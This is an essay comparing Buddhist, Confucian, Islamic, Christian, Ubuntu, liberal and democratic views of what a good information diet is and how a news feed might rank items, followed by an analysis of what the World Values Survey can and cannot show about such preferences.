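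Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher who came to Christian belief but did not join the Church, thought of attention as a kind of waiting. In a 1942 essay on school studies, she observed that pupils trying to pay attention often frown, hold their breath and tense their muscles, and end up attending to nothing. For Weil, real attention means suspending one's own thoughts and staying open to the object. An hour spent failing to solve a geometry problem therefore still trains the capacity that people need for prayer and for love of their neighbour. She held that loving a neighbour who is suffering means being able to ask, "What are you going through?"

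An AI assistant that solves a pupil's geometry problem at once removes the exercise in attention, and a feed that fills every empty moment does something similar. Weil's account offers reasons to leave things out of a feed but little help in ranking what remains, because readers must do the waiting themselves whatever order the posts are in. In *The Need for Roots*, she also proposed special courts to condemn avoidable errors in print, with prison for repeat offenders. Many Christians who admire her view of attention would call that censorship.

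### Leo XIV on easy consensus and easy outrage

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message of 24 January 2026 for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV argues that algorithms designed to maximise engagement reward quick emotions and penalise responses that take longer, such as the effort to understand. He says they also sort people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage", which makes them worse at listening and increases polarisation.

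Leo objects to consensus as well as anger, so a company that responded by removing angry posts and showing people only those they agreed with would fix one problem and worsen the other. He similarly fears that AI companions will surround people with mirrors in which everything is "in our image and likeness", a phrase from Genesis about God's creation of human beings. He worries that people will lose the chance to meet others who are different from them.

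He says there is abundant evidence of the harm but cites none, and the evidence on polarisation is mixed. Around the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. This result doesn't count against his point about quick emotions.

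Leo asks those who run platforms to consider the common good as they would their own children's well-being, and asks developers to be open about their design principles and moderation systems. He says lawmakers should protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. News organisations should label AI-generated material clearly and not put a few extra seconds of attention ahead of the search for truth, and everyone should learn how feeds determine what they see. He does not say how to rank posts, so two companies could both follow the message and build very different feeds.

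Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican on AI, introduced the word "algorethics", which Catholic thinkers use for building ethics into software from the start. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) draws on papal teaching to argue that such design is necessary but not enough. A recommender reduces a person to a profile that it uses to turn behavioural data into recommendations, and it would still do so with gentler ranking weights. Machidon therefore wants regulation and education as well.

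Newspaper editors also simplify their readers, since the same front page has to serve all of them, but they do not adjust it to each reader. The objection has more force when the profile goes on to change the person. Machidon cites a 2023 Amnesty International study of TikTok, which found that users who showed an interest in mental health soon received a stream of distressing content, some of it romanticising self-harm.

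A feed built on these Christian accounts would favour long works that a person can finish. It would show users people who disagree with them, and people in need along with some way to help. It would hold back material that people watch only to despise someone, check whether claims rest on reporting from the place they concern, and label machine-made content. Churches that use short, emotional videos to reach strangers could object that a slower feed would hide the gospel from those least likely to look for it. Catholic scientists would object if a designer took Aquinas's warning about curiosity as a reason to rank astronomy below sermons.

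### Ubuntu and becoming a person through others

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying "a person is a person through other persons". It has no single founding text and draws on proverbs, customs and, more recently, law and philosophy. Van Norren (2023) explains in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* that people attain personhood in this sense over a lifetime. Someone can be fully human biologically without yet having fully attained personhood. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, concluded that people who dehumanise others also damage their own humanity.

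It follows that a mob ridiculing a woman online harms her, itself and the community that lets it happen. A block button hides the abuse from her but does not repair that harm. In a 2006 South African defamation case, *Dikoko v Mokhatla*, Justices Yvonne Mokgoro and Albie Sachs of the Constitutional Court drew on ubuntu to argue that an apology can restore dignity better than money, although the majority left the damages in place. In 2011 the same court ordered three schoolboys who had circulated a doctored image of their deputy principal to apologise as well as pay damages.

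A platform could adapt this by inviting people who have ridiculed someone to apologise, and showing the apology to everyone who saw the insult. The person they ridiculed would need the right to refuse, because a stalker could use an apology as another excuse to make contact.

According to van Norren, Ubuntu also favours deciding by consensus over representative democracy. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, writing about consensus in traditional African politics more generally, explained that people can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about what is true. Counting likes does little to help them reach such an agreement, because it shows only which side is bigger. A feed designed for consensus would keep a dispute in one place, show who had not been heard and give prominence to proposals that opponents could accept. That could work well for a village water committee, but it is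 less clear what it would mean for millions of strangers who have no decision to make together.

### The charge that Ubuntu is a slogan

Many scholars hope that Ubuntu can correct the Western bias of AI ethics, but Yilma (2025) questions that role in *Ethics of AI in Africa*. Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, warns that using Ubuntu uncritically risks tokenism. In a longer version of his argument, *Beyond a buzzword* (Afrika Techno Policy, 2025), he finds that writers often describe a problem such as bias or lost privacy, then introduce Ubuntu as an ethic of care and interdependence without showing that it would change any decision. A company could likewise add the word to its published principles without changing its ranking weights.

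The best reply is to point to decisions that would change, and Nyamnjoh's clearest example concerns privacy. In the usual model, each person controls their own data, and their consent makes its use legitimate. On a relational view, data about one person also affects others, so its use needs collective oversight. Suppose one mourner uploads photographs of a family funeral and agrees that anyone may see them. The platform could recommend them to strangers under the usual model, but would have to ask the family first under the relational one. Van Norren describes a similar pattern in Ubuntu, with more openness expected within a group and stronger protection for the group as a whole.

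But if the elders speak for the family, a woman who wants to post about an uncle's violence may need permission from the people protecting him. Nyamnjoh credits Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) with the African feminist critique that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. A rule of group privacy therefore needs an exception for members who complain about their own group, much as al-Nawawi allowed the victim of an injustice to speak of the wrongdoer's faults.

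### Whether a machine can have ubuntu

Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, argues that chatbots cannot offer the mutual recognition, vulnerability and accountability that Ubuntu depends on, because they imitate human social life without taking part in it. People who confide in them may get used to one-sided relationships. Naidoo also fears a "relational apartheid", in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines while others deal with human beings.

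Even if persons become persons through relationships, a machine wouldn't necessarily become one by entering into enough of them, because those relationships are mutual. What a chatbot tells a user can hurt her, but she can't hurt it back, forgive it or expect it to give something up to make amends.

A more practical reply is that a lonely man in a town with no counsellor is better off with a chatbot than with nobody. That may be true in the short term, but it doesn't remove Naidoo's concern that the chatbot becomes the reason nobody ever hires a counsellor. A service could address both points by putting him in touch with people nearby and measuring how often that worked. Naidoo accepts that designers can build systems that support communities in this way. A feed can do so without having ubuntu itself, just as a meeting hall can.

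A feed built on Ubuntu would show people news of the groups they belong to, requests for help, and disputes they could help settle. It would leave out ridicule and private material that a group had not agreed to release, and hold back accusations until they had been checked with the people concerned. African feminists would want to know who speaks for the group. So would a gay teenager whose family regards his silence as harmony, since strangers in his feed may be the first people to treat him as a person.

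## Liberal and democratic accounts, and where the traditions conflict

A liberal would begin with the teenager rather than his family. Most liberals give parents some say over what a child reads, but on the liberal account a person's attention is their own, and neither elders nor a company may decide what deserves it. A good information diet is therefore one the person would endorse on reflection.

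### A diet the person would endorse

Chomanski (2022), in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy*, bases a right to attention on a right to mental integrity, which protects the mind from interference much as bodily integrity protects the body. Fortney, who builds on this work, explains that people need attention to perceive, remember and decide, so whoever controls it influences all three. In one experiment, many people counting the passes in a video of a ball game failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk across the screen.

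A loud headline is too small a distraction to violate the right, and the right does not entitle a train passenger to read a neighbour's medical records. Consent also matters. In Fortney's example, someone who knowingly accepts a few short advertisements every half hour has no grounds for complaint about them, but does if the app also shows outrageous posts that distract them far more than they planned. Chomanski takes no position on whether companies routinely violate the right.

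Consent to an app's terms is a weak form of endorsement. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses a stronger form from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. People are true to themselves, in one sense, when they act on the desires they endorse. Kärki, in *Autonomy of attention*, applies the distinction to attention. On this account, people have autonomy over their attention when their second-order desires effectively shape their decisions about what to attend to.

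A feed that learns from behaviour mostly learns revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes these from considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. For example, many users complain about the anger online and still click on it. The gap between the two kinds of preference may be systematic, since *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent quick, emotional reactions.

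A curator that follows considered preferences also needs to know what the user would otherwise be doing. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) contrasts a person who would spend the evening doomscrolling elsewhere with a student avoiding revision for an important exam. The curator should try to keep the first person with the most enriching material that will still hold their attention. It should probably give the student a reason to leave.

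Asking people what they want is better than guessing from clicks, but asking can also shape what they want. Brown describes a frustrated lawyer who may realise that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. He accepts this kind of influence because people learn who they are partly from others, and he thinks a recommender can also prompt users to question their identity. But advice helps most when the adviser explains it. If a feed starts showing a boy posts about gay life without explanation, he may think it has revealed something about him, when it was only a guess based on people who resemble him. Brown therefore wants users to have control over recommenders and to be told why they see what they see.

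The liberal account is less neutral among the other accounts than it can seem. It allows a company to give a devout Muslim a feed without gossip and her neighbour a feed full of it, provided each endorses what they get. But the Muslim thinks gossip is wrong whether or not she has endorsed avoiding it, while the liberal curator filters it out only because she asked and would restore it if she changed her mind. The account also leaves out goods that nobody can choose alone. A person may want a country where opponents argue honestly, but she can't bring that about by choosing what appears in her own feed.

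### Four meanings of diversity

Democratic theorists start from those shared goods. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes three kinds of recommender, based on liberal, participatory and deliberative theories of democracy, and sketches a fourth based on critical theories. All four can be "diverse", but in different senses.

Suppose a city is debating a tram line that 60% of residents support and 30% oppose because of the cost. The other 10% are tenants who would lose their homes. A news site can recommend thirty articles about the tram line before the vote.

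In the **liberal** model, citizens need to know enough to vote and may otherwise read what they like. A site might show a resident who never opens tram stories two of them before the vote, and football for the rest of the month. Helberger says a diet of cat videos and celebrity news could be perfectly fine if the reader freely chose it. Popular opinions may get more prominence, as long as nobody deliberately excludes less popular ones. Diversity here means serving the range of things people want to know, and readers should be able to choose how the site ranks stories. A reader who sees only transport policy is in an "expertise bubble", which may be useful to everyone else.

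On the **participatory** model, citizens should take an active part in public life, so editors choose what people ought to know. Diversity means representing all significant interests in society, and a proportional selection would have eighteen articles in favour, nine against on cost and three from the tenants. Helberger is not quite consistent about proportionality, since she first describes it as liberal and contrasts it with participatory equality. The recommender may nudge a reader of celebrity news towards politics, and the articles may be emotional if that gets people to the meeting.

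A **deliberative** recommender would give each side ten articles, because it aims for a fair exchange of reasons rather than a reflection of the balance of opinion. Diversity would depend partly on the reader, since a supporter of the tram needs the best case against it and an opponent needs the best case for it. The tone should be calm and impartial, so a rousing article that succeeds under the participatory model could be a fault under this one.

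A **critical** recommender would put the tenants' articles first and might give them most of the thirty places, because on this account diversity means hearing people usually left out of public debate. Their articles may be angry or deliberately provocative.

Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for diversity. A company's promise of more diversity therefore means little until the company says which kind. Even simple measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) describes an experiment in which Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations. The podcasts each listener played became 11.5% less diverse, while those played across all listeners became almost 6% more diverse.

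Helberger thinks social media feeds already fit the liberal model. This seems generous given her own conditions, which include respect for users' privacy and autonomy. She also says liberals should be suspicious of preselected feeds when users can't see why they received an item or change the settings. An engagement ranking built on revealed preferences can also serve preferences that people wish they didn't have.

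### What the research on diversity assumes

*Diversifying for Democracy* (Hartley and Petrucci, 2024) analysed 57 articles on diversity in news recommenders from computer science and the social sciences. It found that computer scientists rarely say which type of democracy they have in mind or what role journalism should play. Until about 2018, they mostly treated diversity as a way to keep users from getting bored. Later articles present it as a way to protect democracy from filter bubbles, but usually still measure it as a spread of topics or of left-wing and right-wing views.

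These unstated assumptions affect the design. Measuring diversity on a single site leads to pushing politics at a reader who goes there for sport and reads politics elsewhere. A left–right scale can't represent the tenants' view if both parties want the tram. Hartley and Petrucci also object that the literature undervalues lifestyle and service journalism, through which people discuss moral questions and keep up with their communities. Their sample came from two databases and one set of keywords, so it shows a pattern in the research rather than what newsrooms do.

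Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, adds that even the explicit theories are mostly liberal or deliberative, and both kinds look for rational ways to resolve conflict. He proposes including agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and that democracy should make it productive. An agonist would judge the tram coverage by whether the losing side could still contest the decision afterwards, rather than by whether residents moved towards agreement. She would also ask whether readers could challenge the power of the company that ranked the articles.

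### Five items, seven curators

General principles are easy to agree with, so a better comparison uses particular items:

- **War footage:** an authentic video of civilians' bodies after an air strike.
- **Gossip:** a true report, from an unnamed friend, that a singer's marriage is failing.
- **Opposing argument:** a strong case for a political view the user rejects.
- **Religious lesson:** a ten-minute talk on forgiveness by a preacher.
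- **Family news:** a friend's post saying that her father has had a stroke.

Apart from Helberger's views on celebrity news and opposing arguments, most entries in the table are inferences from the traditions' principles, because writers in these traditions seldom discuss these cases. The last row combines the participatory, deliberative and critical models.

| Curator | War footage | Gossip | Opposing argument | Religious lesson | Family news |
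|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | Show seldom, with causes and a way to help, so that attention relieves suffering | Leave out, because it feeds craving and ill will | Show, with a pause before replying so that anger can settle | Offer, if the user finds that it reduces unwholesome states of mind | Show once, without repeated alerts, because it invites compassion |
| Confucian | Report the attack, because rulers must answer for it, but don't make a spectacle of the dead | Remove, because enjoying a private person's trouble is bad conduct | Show, after a reminder of someone the user cares for, because harmony is not sameness | Prefer a text worth rereading, because slow study forms character | Put near the top, because obligations begin with those closest |
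| Islamic | Check it first and keep it apart from jokes, because every killing is grave | Withhold even though it is true, because it is backbiting | Show after checking its factual claims, without ridicule | Recommend to Muslims if the preacher is a sound Muslim teacher, because awareness of God is a necessity | Show, unless the father would dislike people knowing |
| Christian | Show with a way to help, because the victims are neighbours | Leave out if people read it to despise her | Show, because easy agreement makes people worse at listening | Recommend to Christians, because knowledge should lead to God | Show, so that the user can ask what the friend is going through |
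| Ubuntu | Show to build solidarity, but ask the bereaved community first | Leave out, because ridicule damages the whole community | Show beside proposals that both sides could accept | Show if it comes from a community the user belongs to | Show prominently to the people the family wants to tell |
| Liberal | Cover with a warning and let the user decide | Show to people who would endorse reading it, within the limits of her privacy | Make easy to find, but don't push it | Show to anyone who wants it | Show if the friend chose to share it and the user wants it |
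| Democratic | Show, because citizens must judge wars, in a tone that depends on the model | Allow, but nudge heavy readers towards public affairs | Show in proportion, to those who disagree, or when its holders usually go unheard | Include as one of society's significant interests | No firm view, because it is not public business |

Agreement seems clearest on the gossip column's story, which five curators would normally leave out. But their reasons differ, so they may disagree if the facts change. If the singer announces the separation herself, the Islamic objection largely disappears, because she evidently doesn't mind people knowing. The Buddhist objection remains, because the story can still feed craving. If she is leaving because her husband beats her, al-Nawawi's exceptions to the ban on backbiting cover her complaint about him. A single rule against "celebrity gossip" would suit five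 traditions in the original case but be wrong for some of them in the altered cases.

More information about the singer wouldn't resolve the conflict between these five and the liberal, because the liberal thinks a reader's considered wish to read the story counts strongly in its favour, and the others mostly don't. A company can offer a gossip filter to readers who want one, but it still has to choose the default.

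The religious lesson causes a sharper conflict. An Islamic and a Christian curator both have reasons to recommend religious lessons, but different ones. A default that favoured either religion would be unfair to followers of the other and to people with no religion. Matching lessons to each believer's religion avoids some of this unfairness, but it requires the company to infer people's religion, which may be dangerous for a convert whose family shares her tablet.

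All seven accounts would let people see the opposing argument. They differ over whether to promote it, how much space it should get, and whether it may be expressed angrily. These disagreements occur within democratic theory as much as between religions. A Confucian has more in common with a deliberative democrat, who wants a calm exchange, than either has with a critical democrat.

The war footage raises the question of who has the authority to decide whether it is shown. An Ubuntu curator would ask the bereaved community before showing the bodies, but a journalist would object that the army that killed them might control who speaks for that community. A blurred image with a full report would satisfy most of the curators, though perhaps not a critical democrat who thinks that blurring shields comfortable viewers from the violence.

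The traditions seem to conflict over family news only when the feed has room for just one more item. The Confucian would probably choose the news about the friend's father over the news of the air strike, and the participatory democrat would do the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* notes that important moral differences may lie in how much weight people give to values they share. Many cultures honour parents, but the Confucian duty is unusually strict. The *Analects* describes Confucius's student Cengzi, gravely ill, telling his own students to look at his hands and feet to see that he had kept intact the body his parents gave him.

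A list of shared values is therefore not enough to set the ranking weights, because curators who agree that something counts in a post's favour may disagree about how much it counts.

### Testing a shared core

Everyone might still agree on some rules, such as not spreading falsehood, not exploiting compulsion, not exposing people to contempt, and making room for people in need. That agreement becomes less secure when someone has to turn any of these rules into instructions for an engineer.

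A general rule against promoting falsehood is hard to apply across traditions. A Christian and a Muslim each think that some of the other's preaching is false, and neither would want a fact-checker to rule on the resurrection. The saying that permits kind, invented words between people who have quarrelled creates another exception. Curators also disagree about who should do the checking, since some trust officials and others are reporting on them. A narrower rule works better if it only bars promoting an unverified factual accusation against an identifiable person or group when a mistake could seriously harm them. The Islamic duty to verify and the Ubuntu concern for the person accused both directly support this rule. A liberal could accept it as a limit on recommendation, but might resist deleting the post.

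On Frankfurt's account, compulsion involves acting on a desire you don't endorse. A retired man who scrolls for four hours a night and is glad of it is therefore not compelled. A Buddhist may say that craving has shaped his gladness, and a Muslim who regards time as a trust from God may object to the aimlessness even if the man chooses it freely. People who hold any of these views can accept a rule against features that keep users past a limit they have set for themselves. That rule would protect a student who wanted to stop at ten o'clock, but it wouldn't affect the retired man, who is glad to keep scrolling.

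**Contempt.** A ban on ridicule would remove the satire that some Muslim scholars allow and the provocation that a critical recommender is supposed to promote. The traditions agree much more firmly on a rule against recommending the humiliation of a private person for entertainment. Even under that rule, the singer is a hard case, because she is famous but her marriage is not an exercise of power.

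Confucians, Christians and liberals all care about people in need, but they begin in different places. The Confucian begins with relatives, the Christian may begin with a wounded stranger, and the liberal begins with whatever the user has chosen to care about. An engineer therefore could not turn "make room for people in need" into one instruction that satisfied them all.

Three narrow prohibitions therefore remain, at least as limits on what a company recommends. They would rule out some bad feeds but give little guidance on how to rank the thousands of posts that violate none of them.

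### Ess and Wong on what agreement means

Charles Ess, a philosopher of digital media, has spent more than two decades asking how people with different moralities could share an ethics of technology. His answer takes its name from Aristotle's phrase *pros hen*, "towards one", which Aristotle illustrated with the word "healthy". Ess (2020) explains in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* that an apple and an appetite can both be healthy. The apple helps to produce health and the appetite is a sign of it, so the word has two meanings that both relate to one thing, health.

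Ess thinks shared norms can work the same way. In Germany and the United States, privacy is mainly a good for individuals, while in China and Thailand people have protected it mainly as a good for families or groups. He reads these as different interpretations of one norm. Norway restricts recording in public places more tightly than the United States does, but in both countries the rule depends on what the people being recorded expect. Deciding whether two practices interpret the same norm takes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which people develop by practicing and correcting their mistakes.

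Wong (2009) argues in *What Should We Share?* that this leaves too much open. Unless someone specifies what counts as a legitimate common reference point, people can present contradictory practices as interpretations of one norm, which amounts to relativism. For example, a government that reads everyone's messages could claim to protect the privacy of the national family.

Wong considers a second approach, in which the norm has a fixed meaning and each culture justifies it in its own way. He objects that cultures contain rival moral theories. A utilitarian in the West may justify a norm that a Kantian rejects, and Confucians disagree among themselves too. Practical benefits might persuade everyone, but if they were the only justification, a government that ignored them would be incompetent rather than immoral. Similarly, a company that avoids exploiting compulsion only because regulators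 might fine it has no reason to hold back once the risk of fines is gone.

His objection to the second approach is too strong. He shows that a culture might contain arguments on both sides of every norm, but particular Buddhists and particular Muslims can still agree on one. He proposes starting instead from shared values, such as human flourishing or people's capabilities, and admits that this needs much more work. "Flourishing" is also at least as open to interpretation as "privacy".

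Ess's 2020 article answers three later objections from Wong: that people can misuse this pluralism to excuse evils, that it tolerates too much, and that it can't resolve conflicts. Ess replies to the first that people also misuse just war theory, and that practical wisdom includes noticing and correcting errors. He partly concedes the third, saying that pluralism is only one tool and that people must sometimes take a stand. His own stand begins with human freedom, from which he derives respect, equality and rights, including the right to disobey. That starting point is defensible but close to the liberal's position, so his pluralism isn't neutral in the dispute at the hardest points.

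Aristotle's example also fits bodies better than feeds, because an information diet has no agreed outcome like bodily health. The Buddhist points to freedom from craving, the Confucian to good relationships and the liberal to a life the person endorses. These may overlap, but nobody has shown that they are the same, so Wong's first objection is especially strong here. In a separate article, *The 'Good Life' in Intercultural Information Ethics*, Wong complains that the field has concentrated on what is right and just and neglected the good life, the part of ethics that a "healthy" diet mostly concerns.

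### Hazards of the comparison

A table with one row for each tradition can lead readers to treat a tradition as uniform or unchanging, a mistake that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* calls perennialism. A Buddhist row based on the image of the skinless cow, for instance, would contain "show less" five times. Anyone who relies on such a table should check each entry by looking for a serious thinker in the same tradition who would reverse it. If one is easy to find, the entry describes only one school within the tradition.

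Choosing convenient texts is harder to detect, because every quotation may be accurate. A company could cite Simone Weil on attention but omit her proposal for courts to punish errors in print, or cite the Qur'an on verifying news but omit its instruction to lower the gaze. The resulting principles would sound ancient and match what the company already planned to do. One safeguard is to choose the texts before seeing which product decision they would support, with help from people who live by them and disagree with one another.

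The comparison can also make other traditions look too much like one's own, an error that the encyclopedia, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, calls descriptive chauvinism. All seven rows answer a question that comes from software design, which is what a curator should do with an item. A Muslim who thinks there should be no endless feed, or a Buddhist who thinks the reader's training matters more than the item, might reject that question but has to answer it here. The opposite error is to treat the liberal row as neutral and the others as "cultural".

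Similar verdicts can also mislead. *Culture Ethical System and Global Information Ethics* (2017) quotes the philosopher Rafael Capurro's warning that a *pros hen* approach may oversimplify apparent convergences. He advised examining where each claim comes from. The altered gossip cases are a small example of this.

A user's country doesn't reliably indicate the user's moral tradition, but a worldwide company may be tempted to treat it as if it did, because it usually knows the country and often doesn't know the user's beliefs. It might give China the Confucian settings and Kuwait the Islamic ones. But China also has Daoist, Buddhist and Marxist moral thought, and Confucians live in many other places. In Kuwait, according to research by Deborah Wheeler that Ess describes, young men and women used chatrooms to talk to each other despite a taboo on doing so without a chaperone, and some went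 on to marry for love. They rejected other things that came with the internet, such as pornography, so neither an "Islamic" nor a "Western" setting would have matched their choices.

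## What the World Values Survey can and cannot show

A company that gave every Kuwaiti an "Islamic" feed would be guessing what Kuwaitis value. It could look for the answer in the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in more than 120 societies since 1981 about religion, family, work, politics and trust. Social scientists rely on the survey heavily, and some AI researchers use it to check whose values a language model's answers resemble. It is good evidence of what people in a country care about in general, but it has no question about what makes a good information diet.

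### Who runs it and whom it reaches

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the survey as an offshoot of the European Values Study. An academic body, the World Values Survey Association, now coordinates it, and a national team in each country arranges the interviews. The seventh wave officially ran from 2017 to 2022. According to the European Values Study, the association closed the wave in April 2024 after adding interviews from Uzbekistan and 2023 interviews from India. The file that combines this wave with the European study's own interviews holds answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions.

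Each country's team draws a random sample of adults who have lived in private households there for at least six months, whatever their citizenship. The World Values Survey rules for the seventh wave required an effective sample of 1,200 in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller ones, and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as India. The effective sample is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. Because neighbours tend to resemble each other, teams that interview several people in the same neighbourhood need more interviews to reach the required effective sample.

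An effective sample of 1,200 puts a national percentage within about three points of the truth 19 times out of 20. That is precise enough to describe a country but not its minorities. A religious group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 60 respondents, and a percentage for them could be off by almost 13 points. Teams also did not have to translate the questionnaire into languages spoken by less than 15% of the population, so speakers of those languages may have had to answer in a second language. Companies face a further obstacle because the dataset's terms exclude commercial use.

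The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* gives 2024 to 2026 as the planned period, but the South African team expects the wave to finish by the end of 2028. That team, whose work Alexander describes in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, interviewed 4,000 people in seven languages in late 2024. In Europe, the WVS is working with the European Values Study, whose *Survey 2026* (2025) lists fieldwork continuing into 2027.

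The World Values Survey has not yet released an international file from its eighth wave, and the download menu in its *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* stops at the seventh. Comparisons between many countries therefore still have to use the seventh wave or earlier ones. Some national results from the eighth wave are available. *World Values Survey* (2026), published by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis and based on 1,200 interviews, reports that Greek confidence in the press had risen by 13.6 points since 2017, although the press remained one of the least trusted institutions in the country.

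### The map of cultures

The survey's best-known product is a map that Inglehart devised with the political scientist Christian Welzel. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains its two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

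A country's position comes from ten indicators. Five of them mostly determine its height on the map:

- how important God is in people's lives
- whether they want children to learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination
- whether abortion can be justified
- how proud they are of their nationality
- whether they would welcome more respect for authority

The other five mostly determine how far to the right it sits: whether people put economic and physical security ahead of free speech and having a say, how happy they are, whether they think homosexuality can be justified, whether they have signed a petition, and whether they think most people can be trusted.

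The researchers average each country's answers and then apply factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that rise and fall together across countries. This produces two dimensions and a weight for each indicator. A country's position on a dimension is a weighted sum of its average answers, much as a post's score is a weighted sum of predicted responses. Together the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on the ten indicators.

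None of the ten indicators behind the map concerns news or entertainment, so two countries could be close together on it even if their people disagreed completely about gossip or war footage. The map also shows country averages rather than individuals, so a devout Swede doesn't contradict Sweden's position near the secular end.

The map's defenders point out that the same two dimensions have reappeared in every wave and that countries have kept much the same positions relative to each other. But the countries have also shifted as a group. As populations become richer and better educated, younger generations tend to be more secular and to value self-expression more. The association describes this as an "emancipatory moral progression". Many liberals would agree, but a Confucian, for whom humaneness begins with obligations to kin, could see the change as a loss. A company that read the map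 as a scale of progress would take the liberal side without noticing.

### The questions nearest to an information diet

Four groups of questions in the seventh-wave World Values Survey questionnaire come closest to the subject.

The most direct group of questions (Q201 to Q208) asks where people learn "what is going on in this country and the world". Respondents say whether they use each of eight sources daily, weekly, monthly, less than monthly or never. The sources are a daily newspaper, television news, radio news, mobile phone, email, the internet, social media, and talk with friends or colleagues. These categories overlap. Someone who reads her newspaper's Facebook page on her phone each morning could answer "daily" for the phone, the internet, social media and perhaps the newspaper. The questions also don't measure time spent, so "daily" could mean five minutes or five hours a day.

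In the next group of questions, respondents rate their confidence in various organisations, including the press (Q66) and television (Q67), on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "none at all". Elsewhere they estimate how many journalists are involved in corruption and how often television news favours the governing party at elections. These questions are closer to a judgement of content, but they concern whether news organisations behave properly, not which stories deserve attention.

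A third group (Q7 to Q17) lists eleven qualities that children can learn at home, such as good manners, independence, imagination, tolerance, religious faith, unselfishness and obedience. Respondents may choose no more than five. The limit is useful because it makes people set priorities, which a designer of ranking weights also has to do. But a parent who leaves out obedience may still value it and have ranked it sixth. Parents who choose independence may also still want to decide which videos their ten-year-old watches.

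Finally, respondents say whether their government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, to monitor emails and other information exchanged on the internet, and to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge (Q196 to Q198). Someone might let the police read emails to prevent a bombing and still object to officials choosing what appears in a feed. The questions also cover only governments, so the answers don't show what respondents would let a company do.

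The survey therefore roughly measures how often people use a source, but not what information they take in, how they pay attention to it, or how their use affects others. It also doesn't measure how often people think they should use a source. Someone who checks social media every day may believe that once a week would be better.

### Trust in the press has not fallen everywhere

Hanitzsch, Van Dalen and Steindl (2017), in *Caught in the Nexus*, used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to test whether trust in journalism had collapsed worldwide. For each of 45 countries, they compared how many people had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the press in the earliest available survey and in the one from 2010 to 2014. Trust had fallen significantly in 24 countries and had risen in 14. Japan had the largest rise. The United States had the largest fall, and accounts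 of a worldwide collapse often draw on American evidence.

The table gives their figures for seven countries and the number of people the seventh-wave teams later interviewed in each. The interview counts come from the World Values Survey (2023) catalogue entries for Argentina, Chile, China and Egypt and the World Values Survey (2024) entries for Mexico, Turkey and the United States.

| Country | Trusted the press, earliest survey | Trusted the press, 2010–2014 | Interviews in the seventh wave |
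|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 46.8% | 36.3% | 1,003 (2017) |
| Chile | 42.7% | 53.9% | 1,000 (2018) |
| China | 54.8% | 69.7% | 3,036 (2018) |
| Egypt | 69.4% | 41.7% | 1,200 (2018) |
| Mexico | 36.2% | 29.9% | 1,741 (2018) |
| Turkey | 41.8% | 40.8% | 2,415 (2018) |
| United States | 55.9% | 22.8% | 2,596 (2017) |

The trust figures are more than ten years old, and the Greek results show how much trust can change in eight years.

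Hanitzsch and colleagues found that trust in parliament, government and political parties was by far the best predictor of a person's trust in the press, so high trust is not a reliable sign that people approve of what the press prints. Countries where political trust fell between one wave and the next also tended to lose trust in the press. The data can't show which drives the other, or whether something else drives both. An American who answers "none at all" about the press may be expressing disgust with the whole political class, and a company that responded by showing Americans less news would have misunderstood the answer. Hanitzsch and colleagues add that very high trust may be undesirable too, because democracies benefit from a sceptical public.

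### From a Turkish average to a Turkish user

In the World Values Survey (2024), 1,891 of the 2,415 people interviewed in Turkey in 2018 (78.3%) said they got information from television news every day. Suppose a company concludes from this figure that its default feed in Turkey should open with television news clips.

That belief is wrong about 515 people in the sample. Of these, 300 watched weekly, 113 monthly, 51 less often and 51 never. Another nine people gave no usable answer. If a million users of the app had the same habits as the sample, the company would be wrong about roughly 213,000 of them. The real number is probably higher, since people who use a social media app are likely to be younger than Turkish adults in general. According to the catalogue, its figures are counts of cases in the file, which analysts must weight before describing the population.

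Even when the company is right about how often a user sees the news, it doesn't know how often she thinks she should. She might see it every evening because her father has it on during dinner, and she might either believe that a good citizen should watch it or long for a quiet meal. The company has inferred her habit from an average, and then her ideal from her habit. Better sampling can't fix the second inference, which an engagement ranking also makes when it treats clicks as considered preferences.

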